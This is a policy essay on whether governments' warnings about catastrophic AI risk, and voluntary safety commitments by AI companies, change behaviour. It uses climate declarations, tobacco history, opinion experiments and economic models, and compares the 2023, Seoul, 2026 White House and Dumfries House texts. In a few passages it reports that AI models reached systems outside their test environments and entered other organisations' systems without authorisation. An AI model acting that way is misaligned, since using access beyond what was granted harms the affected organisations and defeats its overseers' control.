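An official warning changes developers' behaviour only under fairly demanding conditions. Developers must prefer joint restraint to winning the race, since a company that wants to race whatever the others do will not slow down just because everyone has heard the same warning. They must also understand the warning in roughly the same way and be able to see whether their rivals have slowed down. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which helped create common knowledge, but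 the text was too vague to show what either government thought a developer should stop doing.

Some policymakers and people in the AI industry seem to hold mistaken beliefs about one another. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A page on the book's website, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AI under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to fix the problem. An adviser on AI policy told the writers in June 2025 that Congress mostly did not believe the companies' own statements that they were building superintelligence. These are campaigners' impressions of the people they met, and they are more than a year old. But if they are even partly right, a public warning from a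 government that has examined the models could correct both groups' beliefs.

Climate emergency declarations, in which a council or parliament formally states that climate change requires urgent action, offer a test of how public statements spread between governments. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021) studied 300 declarations from 24 countries. About 14% cited the example of other local governments, and many were worded so similarly that the councils had probably shared templates. *The role of UK local government in delivering on net zero* (Gudde, Oakes and colleagues) reports that 106 British councils declared an emergency in July 2019 alone. Governments clearly pay attention to one another's declarations. However, copying a declaration is much easier than copying a policy, and AI companies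 have to worry that less cautious rivals will overtake them, which isn't a concern for a council reducing its emissions.

### Staff and money

A warning can also change what a government does. For this to affect AI developers, the speaker must have some control over budgets, and the money must reach people who can examine AI models or draft rules for them. A larger testing institute achieves little if companies refuse it access. A warning can only have led to funding that was decided after it. Britain's extra £500 million was already in the Budget when Burnham gave his warning.

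The evidence on what follows a climate emergency declaration is mixed. Gudde and colleagues read the public records of 308 British local authorities that had declared an emergency by November 2020. Only seven had published a plan for delivering what they promised, although 162 had undertaken to write one, and 77% had not said publicly how they would fund the work. The researchers then looked more closely at a sample of 42, of which 29 had a plan or expected to publish one in 2020. PCAN's *We've declared a climate emergency, now what?* (2024), from a British network on local climate action, similarly reports that 62% of declaring councils had a new or updated plan by the end of 2020.

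Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues found little in the declarations that would force a change. Only ten of the 300 made provision for funding, and 68% proposed no direct change to how the council governed. The researchers coded only the declarations, so their findings cover what councils intended, not what they did afterwards. A later study followed councils in the Australian state of Victoria for longer, and *Beyond the words*, a summary of it by the campaign group Climate Emergency Declaration, is more encouraging. Of 39 councils that declared an emergency between 2016 and 2022, 34 later wrote dedicated climate plans. The summary does not show whether their emissions fell.

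Plans usually followed declarations, but the declarations may not have caused them. Councils that already care about climate change are more likely both to declare an emergency and to write a plan. In Britain, Gudde and colleagues found that all 97 Labour-led authorities had declared one, compared with 56% of Conservative-led ones. Nearly a quarter of the declarations in the 24-country study cited an existing record of environmental commitment, and Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues concluded that most cities had done little more than they already planned to do. A fairer test would compare the 39 Victorian councils with the state's other 40, preferably matching councils that had similar politics and budgets beforehand.

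It is also hard to tell whether a warning about AI caused new spending. Sunak announced a testing institute in the same speech in which he mentioned extinction, but a prime minister worried enough to give that speech might well have created the institute even if he hadn't given it.

### Making inaction costly

A leader who publicly warns of a catastrophe and then does nothing to prevent it looks negligent. Political scientists call the resulting loss of support an audience cost. It can change a leader's behaviour only if the leader is still in office and someone remembers the warning and can punish them for inaction. The warning must also come with a promise precise enough for people to notice when the leader breaks it.

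Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues argue that councils damage their credibility if they declare an emergency and then do little. A target with a date gives voters something to check, but only 9% of the declarations in their study set specific targets for the city. In Villingen-Schwenningen, in Germany, officials said that committing to the declaration "would not hurt", which suggests that they did not expect serious consequences if they failed to act. British councils were more specific. Gudde and colleagues found that 237 had set a target date and 179 of these had chosen 2030. That was usually more than ten years away, so many of the councillors who voted for it would have left office before anyone could judge the result.

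There is little sign so far of an audience cost for governments that drop their warnings about AI. Governments that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration left catastrophic risk out of the Paris statement and faced no obvious backlash. Sunak, Biden and Harris had left office by then, and their successors could drop the subject without contradicting themselves because they had not made the warnings. Critics can hold Burnham to more, because he named a forum and a date for an agreement, but he could still blame other countries if the G20 refused.

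For developers, the consequences of failing to act after a warning are more likely to be legal. A company can hardly claim it did not know about a danger that a head of government has announced, and people who sue it may use the warning as evidence.

### What AI warnings do to public opinion

Voters and customers can put pressure on governments and companies only if warnings change what they think or do. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The researchers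 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on the rating scale. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, some chance findings are likely, so an effect counts as significant here only if it remained significant after a correction for multiple testing.

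| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not comparable | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not comparable | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |
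| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one result suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42, but the drop disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement on a larger sample. In every group, people remained more worried about immediate harms from AI than about existential ones.

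The experiments are good evidence that warnings don't crowd out other worries in an individual's mind, at least shortly after reading them. They don't settle what happens inside institutions, where a minister's time and a research budget are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes this point about the experiments and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented social and environmental harms. The experimental result and this argument could both be true, since it is easier for a voter to worry about two problems at once than for a small government department to work on both.

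Changing someone's belief by a quarter of a point also doesn't mean they will write to a legislator. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, and each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the scale of a catastrophe was probably not what put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk is too abstract and that people avoid reminders of their own death.

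The researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI, but the result goes against many campaigners' instincts, which makes it more believable. But because participants had to choose between messages, the results show how the messages rank, not how persuasive each one is, and a message in last place might still persuade some people. The study also relied on what people said would motivate them rather than counting signatures.

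Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. These figures predate the cyberattacks and resignations of 2026, which may have made catastrophic risk feel less remote.

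Neither study tested whether the same warning has a different effect when it comes from a minister. People might believe a head of government more than a headline because he has advisers with access to the models, or less if they voted against him. The results suggest that an official's warning is more likely to create public pressure if it is linked to things people already recognise, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, than if it describes extinction in general terms.

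### Whether warnings speed up the race

Some critics think that warnings about AI do harm because they advertise its power. The dangers of smoking and CFCs did not make them more attractive, but AI's danger and usefulness often come from the same ability. A model that could help design a pathogen could probably also help design a vaccine, and a government that hears about AI-enabled cyberattacks may decide it needs the same capability. Investors may hear a warning about superintelligence as a prediction of enormous profits. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* includes a version of this objection from the perspective of poorer countries. One of its authors argues that when wealthy groups emphasise existential risk, they intensify investment in the digital economy, while poorer countries bear the resulting injustices.

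*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the investment boom. ChatGPT attracted money and attention to AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The dates fit this account, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about six months before the extinction statement. Warnings could still have prolonged the boom after it began. To find out, researchers would need to compare investment before and after particular warnings and account for the new models that companies released in the same weeks.

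Governments do not need official warnings to race each other on AI. The American government treated AI as a race with China while avoiding talk of catastrophe. Rival states and companies also learn far more about AI's power from using the models than from ministers' speeches.

This reply is reasonable, but it also weakens one argument for warnings. If everyone who matters already knows how powerful AI is, they are unlikely to learn much about its dangers from a speech either. The case for warnings would then rest mainly on common knowledge, government money and accountability.

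The effect of a warning probably also depends on its content. A speech that presents AI as a decisive weapon gives a rival country a reason to build it first, while a speech about losing control of AI gives it less reason to, because an uncontrollable system would also harm the country that built it. This difference depends on the rival believing that loss of control is likely and not assuming that its own engineers would manage better.

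### False comfort

Another worry is that a warning reassures people that somebody is in charge. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues consider this danger for climate declarations. If councils see the declaration as the decisive act and feel they have done their part, it could set back the policies it was meant to encourage. *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, a study of London boroughs, comes close to endorsing that view, because it treats declarations partly as action in themselves, as well as a spur to more.

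Yudkowsky and Soares's website, *If Anyone Builds It*, reports that Google's chief executive called the underlying risk of human extinction from AI "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it is, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. Someone who reasons this way could take each official warning as a sign that humanity has begun to rally, and carry on building AI.

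An industry can respond to a warning by reassuring its customers, as cigarette makers did. Filter cigarettes had 1% of the American market in 1952. After the first widespread publicity about smoking and cancer, manufacturers advertised filters as removing the harmful parts of smoke, and the share reached 38% by 1957. Low-tar brands similarly rose from 4% of the market in 1970 to 56% in 1981. Surveys in the 1970s found that many smokers believed some cigarettes carried little or no risk. The 1989 chapter that reports these figures raises the possibility that some smokers died because they switched brands when they would otherwise have quit, though nobody had worked out the net effect on health. An AI developer could likewise respond to an official warning with a visible safeguard that reassures customers and legislators but does little to reduce the risk.

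How much comfort people take probably depends on what the warning contains. AISI's letter to Burnham was so frank about the limits of safety research that it is hard to read as a promise that the government has the problem under control. The available evidence also gives the objection only limited support. People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not become consistently less worried about other harms after reading about existential ones, and most of the Victorian councils kept working on climate plans after making their declarations. But the people in the experiments were not deciding whether to pass a law, and a council can write a plan without cutting any emissions. Researchers could test the objection more directly by giving some legislators only a warning and others the same warning with news of a voluntary agreement, then asking both groups how urgently they want a law.

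## How voluntary commitments between governments and AI companies are made

Unlike a public warning, a voluntary commitment lets outsiders check later whether companies did what they promised. Its value depends heavily on who wrote the first draft and who is responsible for following up.

Frontier developers have made four notable sets of promises since 2023. The White House announced the first in July 2023. Britain and South Korea arranged the second for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and President Trump signed the third with six companies in September 2026. The fourth, the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, resulted from a meeting that King Charles III called.

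### Convening and drafting

A government may help most by inviting rival companies to talks. Companies that agreed on safety limits in private could face antitrust complaints and would struggle to trust one another. Few chief executives decline a president's invitation, and it gives them political cover, though not immunity from antitrust law. Several technology executives met Biden and Harris at the White House in May 2023. By 21 July, Federal Times reported, the administration had brokered an agreement with seven companies and consulted several other countries about it.

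The first draft of the 2026 AI industry pledge came from one of the companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who talked about AI with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, when they sat together at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text. The process took about a week.

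Whoever writes the first draft largely decides what the others will argue about. Several of the executives at the lunch had called for slower development of frontier models, but the final text doesn't limit the pace of development. Nobody has reported whether a limit was ever considered. The advantage of a draft from inside the industry is that the other companies can be fairly sure they are able to meet its terms. For the same reason, it is unlikely to include much that they would find hard.

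### What each side wanted

In 2023 both the White House and the companies described the commitments as a step towards law. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also announced that the administration would develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. The pledges gave Biden something to show in the meantime. Technology executives had also called for regulation, although Federal Times reported that smaller competitors suspected costly rules would help the biggest companies by making it harder for everyone else to compete.

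Trump wanted to calm the public without restricting the industry. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, he promised on the morning of the lunch never to stifle the technology. He also announced that the executives would do more for towns that object to new data centres, for example by supporting local schools, but this promise was separate from the accord. Congress was not offering an alternative. Duball reported that Johnson called an earlier House report on AI obsolete and said agreement on legislation was "elusive".

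The companies had their own reasons to sign a commitment that week. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. OpenAI had also halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch. A joint promise let the companies respond together, so none looked uniquely dangerous.

The government and the companies did not need to agree on what the accord was for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord postpones the question of legislation by allowing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei could read this as a plan and Sacks as a remote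 possibility.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* lists their eight promises:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack their own models to find weaknesses (red teaming), looking for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
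2. Share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a body that can develop common standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying them rewards.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them.
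6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, its suitable uses and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises vary widely in precision. The fifth, on watermarking, is detailed enough to have exceptions. A watermark should identify the service or model that made a recording but not the user, and an AI assistant's default voice needs no watermark because listeners can easily tell it is artificial. The eighth is so broad that a company could keep it simply by selling its products to hospitals. The first is in between, since the companies promised outside testing but, as Federal Times noted, did not name who would do it or who would hold them to account.

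Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. This exempted every model then on the market, so companies could sign without changing how they handled existing products. The exemption has mattered less each year because the leading developers have long since surpassed those 2023 models. But the commitments did not specify how to measure which models were more powerful overall, so a company could decide whether a borderline model counted. California's legislators avoided this problem in SB 53 by setting the threshold in computing operations.

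The companies also agreed that their promises would last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect. This fits the idea of a pledge as a temporary measure until legislation passes, and it does not depend on who is president, so Biden's departure did not release anyone. However, the clause does not specify whose regulations count, and a company could argue that SB 53 or the EU's AI Act now covers some of the same issues. A weak law on the same subjects could also release the companies from a stronger promise, which gives a company that finds its promises burdensome a reason to support such a law.

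The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement, but thought a company that broke a public promise might have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, covered a narrower subject and had a much wider membership. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. The original group included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, as well as most of the leading American developers.

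Their central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Each company would work through the same steps:

1. Assess the severe risks a model might pose, before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them and give examples.
3. Test whether a model has crossed a threshold, and monitor how close it is.
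4. Describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold, and what the company will do if they fail.

A company might, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model had reached the threshold, the company would add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights, and then assess the remaining risk. If safeguards could not bring the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

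That last promise is the most demanding in any of the four texts, because it is the only one that could require a company to give up a product. How much it restricts a company depends on the threshold, which each company chooses for itself. The companies agreed that they should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but no government has a veto. A cautious developer may therefore have to stop much earlier than a reckless one that chooses a threshold no model is likely to reach. The main protection against this is that the frameworks are published, so outsiders can compare them and criticise the weak ones.

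The idea came from the industry. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023 and OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul announcement. The promise mostly confirmed what these three companies were already doing, but companies such as Samsung and Naver had to write a framework from scratch.

Unlike the 2023 promises, the Seoul commitments had a clear deadline. The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A series of summits suits voluntary commitments because each host can ask what the companies have done since the last one, and a company that has done nothing faces embarrassment on a known date. But this depends on the next host wanting to ask, and by the deadline the French government had shifted its summit towards investment and jobs. No official body was responsible for assessing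 the frameworks.

The companies could revise their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. They could also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm from disclosure was out of proportion to the benefit to society. Both provisions are reasonable in a young field, but a company under pressure from a competitor could use either to weaken its framework quietly.

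### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump posted the third text online on 29 September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signed page also has a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. He ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day. The accord therefore applies to the frontier models that companies already train and sell, not only to machines that surpass humans.

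Six people signed alongside the president: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed voluntary commitments in 2023 and in Seoul, so they had no general objection to them. The lack of their signatures is a substantial gap, because both develop their own models and run many of the data centres that other developers use.

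webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
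- **An internal team.** Employees check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all of these groups and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause on hacking with recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The 2023 promises also reflected the worries of their time, including faked images and biased systems, neither of which appears in the four layers. Companies and officials tend to write promises about the most recent problems, which makes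 the promises relevant but may leave them behind the technology.

The structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Staff keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again, and a committee of directors reads the results. This is a sensible model, because a problem goes unnoticed only if several groups of people miss it. But financial auditors test a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company did not write. Under the accord, the company decides what its controls are meant to do and the external auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed.

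The board committee has a related weakness at some companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors who oversee its models would depend on him for their seats while reviewing his decisions. They might still be useful if they were willing to resign publicly.

None of the four layers gives a government body any role. The companies do not promise to publish the auditors' findings, though they hope the arrangement will give the public confidence in the technology. They also make no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A company must fix any serious fault an auditor finds, but it can keep the model on the market while it does so.

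Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They promise to carry out the four steps whether or not a law ever requires them, so the accord, unlike the 2023 commitments, does not expire when regulation takes effect.

Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. The text supports Pascal's doubts more than Narayanan's praise, since on 29 September it contained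 no dates or penalties.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the lunch, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are undersecretary of defence Emil Michael, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, its members also include the vice president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary.

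Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, now helps to run the body that follows up the accord. His role matters because the FTC is the agency most likely to act against a company that breaks a public promise, but he has not said that he would use its powers to uphold the accord. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

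The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, explains that this began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, in which to settle how the government should handle AI. The group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
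- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government about incidents. In the week of the meeting, the four leaders told AI companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". The meeting covered no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the government would do to a company that ignored the leaders.

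In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) reports that Clayton may let AI companies police themselves through a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such an organisation for American stockbrokers. That organisation can fine brokers or expel them from the business because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Without a similar law, a developer expelled from an AI organisation could stay in business.

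### The deadlines of December 2026 and January 2027

The accord's first deadlines came out of a meeting between the six companies and the task force on 3 December 2026. The White House posted the results on X that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

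These dates make the accord much easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. The companies also have some reason to meet the January deadline, because it falls about two weeks before the task force's 120 days run out, and Clayton's group could consider their record when it decides what the government should do.

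However, the deadlines mostly cover setup, and the harder parts of the accord still have no date. A company must hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January, but the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish an assessment or for the controls to be fully working. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the controls are to cover "critical areas" that nobody has defined.

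Companies also face no penalty for missing a deadline. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, within days of promising the White House a body for sharing information and developing standards. One voluntary commitment produced an institution that a later commitment could use under a different president. A single channel is efficient, but the government may hear an agreed industry position where it might otherwise have heard six different answers.

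### The Dumfries House Principles

In autumn 2026 King Charles invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House, a mansion in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the Dumfries House Principles. About two months later, in early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed them.

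LaCasse describes ten principles whose two main goals are to protect the environment and ensure that AI serves people. Developers are to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear how far the principles bind the signatories.

A British monarch has prestige and a reputation for standing outside party politics, which may help rivals to talk frankly. King Charles said that the talks had included "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". But unlike a president, neither he nor a foundation can propose a law or threaten a company with one. The companies therefore risked little whether they agreed or refused. This may be why Microsoft, which stayed out of the White House accord, was willing to sign.

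The negotiations lasted several times as long as those for the accord but produced a less specific text. Longer negotiations don't make a promise more precise unless someone involved pushes for precision. General principles can still be useful later. A shareholder or journalist can ask a company how a product fits with keeping humans in control, and officials drafting Burnham's proposed international compact could borrow language that the companies have already accepted.

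### The four texts compared

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Dumfries House, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | Mixed: detailed on watermarks, vague on research | Fairly high on method, but companies set their own thresholds | Moderate on who checks, low on what counts as safe | Low |
| **Deadline** | None | Frameworks due by February 2025 | None at first; since December, dates for setting up teams, auditors and standards | None reported |
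| **Verification** | Outside testers, not named; public reports | Publication, with exceptions for sensitive details | External auditor and board committee; no promise to publish findings | None reported |
| **Coverage** | Seven American companies at first; mostly models beyond the 2023 frontier | Sixteen companies from several continents at first; frontier models | Six American companies, without Microsoft and Amazon; frontier models | At least five large companies; AI in general |
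| **Exit** | Ends when regulation covers the same issues | Companies may change their approach if they explain why | No end date; promises continue even if no law follows | Unclear |

Later texts are stronger than earlier ones in some ways and weaker in others. The accord requires a check by someone outside the company, which the Seoul commitments do not, but it lacks their rule about when to stop. All six companies that signed the accord had also joined the Seoul commitments, so their new auditors could test them against the thresholds in their own published frameworks. That would give the phrase "operating as intended" a much more definite meaning. The accord does not require this, but a company could write it into its auditor's contract before 31 December.

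## Why a company would keep a promise that no court enforces

No court can fine a company for missing the accord's deadlines, so a company that meets them must have another reason. Economists who studied voluntary pollution agreements in the 1990s suggested that a company that fears an expensive law may make a cheaper promise to head it off. But a company that only wants to avoid the law would profit most by signing and then doing nothing, so there must be another explanation for why it would keep the promise.

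### How much a company will promise

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator who asks a polluter to cut its emissions voluntarily while a legislature may or may not impose cuts by law. The polluter compares the certain cost of the agreement with the uncertain cost of the law. In its simplest form, it accepts if

V ≤ p × L

where V is the burden of the promise, L is what the law would cost the company, and p is the chance that the legislature passes it.

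Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cost the company 100. If the law has a 0.3 chance of passing, refusing to promise anything has an expected cost of 30, so the company will accept a burden of up to 30. If the chance falls to 0.1, the most a government can obtain falls to 10, even though the danger has not changed.

Officials make a similar comparison. If the law would be worth 150 to the public, a 0.3 chance of getting it is worth 45, so a promise must be worth more than 45 to be better than waiting. If the chance is only 0.1, the threshold falls to 15. A weak threat therefore lowers both what a company will offer and what officials should accept. The two sides can still find a good bargain if the promise is cheaper to carry out than the law. The working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) gives flexibility and lower compliance costs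 as the attractions of voluntary agreements.

The formula assumes that a promise removes the threat of a law altogether. The White House negotiated the promises of 2023 and 2026, but it cannot guarantee that outcome because Congress and the states write the laws. If a promise only cuts the chance of a law from 0.3 to 0.2, it is worth 10 to the company instead of 30.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A company that expects the decisive advances in AI within two years has little to fear from a statute that will take three years to pass.

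### Where the threat comes from

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) includes the people who demand the law in its model. Consumers must pay to organise politically, and companies can restrain themselves just enough to make organising not worth the cost. Suppose a law would bring consumers a benefit of 50 and campaigning for it would cost them 20. If companies voluntarily provide 31, the law would add only 19, so consumers don't campaign. They do slightly better than the 30 they would have had after campaigning and winning, but they get much less protection than the law would have given them.

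Maxwell and his colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the regulatory threat. They found that companies cut their releases when membership rose. This supports the theory, although places with more conservationists probably also have more customers and employees who dislike pollution, and companies may have been responding to them. If the theory is right, a campaign such as ControlAI's could get stronger promises by making it easier for people to organise, even if Parliament never passed a bill.

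The threat of a US federal law was fairly weak when the companies signed the accord. In mid-September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. A few days earlier, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had described senators as divided over how far legislation should go. Trump opposed regulation. State laws kept some pressure on the companies, but a promise to the White House could do little to stop those laws.

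Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out stronger ones, offering companies modest help and good publicity instead of a threat. A signing ceremony at the White House fits this description fairly well.

### When keeping the promise pays

Once a company has signed, it has to decide whether to do what it promised. It keeps the promise if

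c ≤ d × (R + q × L)

where c is the cost of keeping it, d is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, R is the damage to the company's reputation, and q is how much a known breach raises the chance of a law.

Suppose keeping the promise costs 30, a scandal would cost 20 in reputation, and a breach would raise the chance of the law by 0.2. With L still at 100, getting caught costs 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40. If the chance of detection is 0.5, the expected penalty is 20, and the company breaks its promise. If the chance is 0.8, the expected penalty is 32, and the company keeps its promise. A modest improvement in monitoring therefore changes the company's decision only if it raises the chance of detection past 0.75.

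Broken commitments are harder to detect in AI than in many kinds of pollution control. An inspector can sample the water downstream of a factory, but someone outside an AI company usually can't tell whether its staff ran a dangerous-capability test properly or ignored a worrying result.

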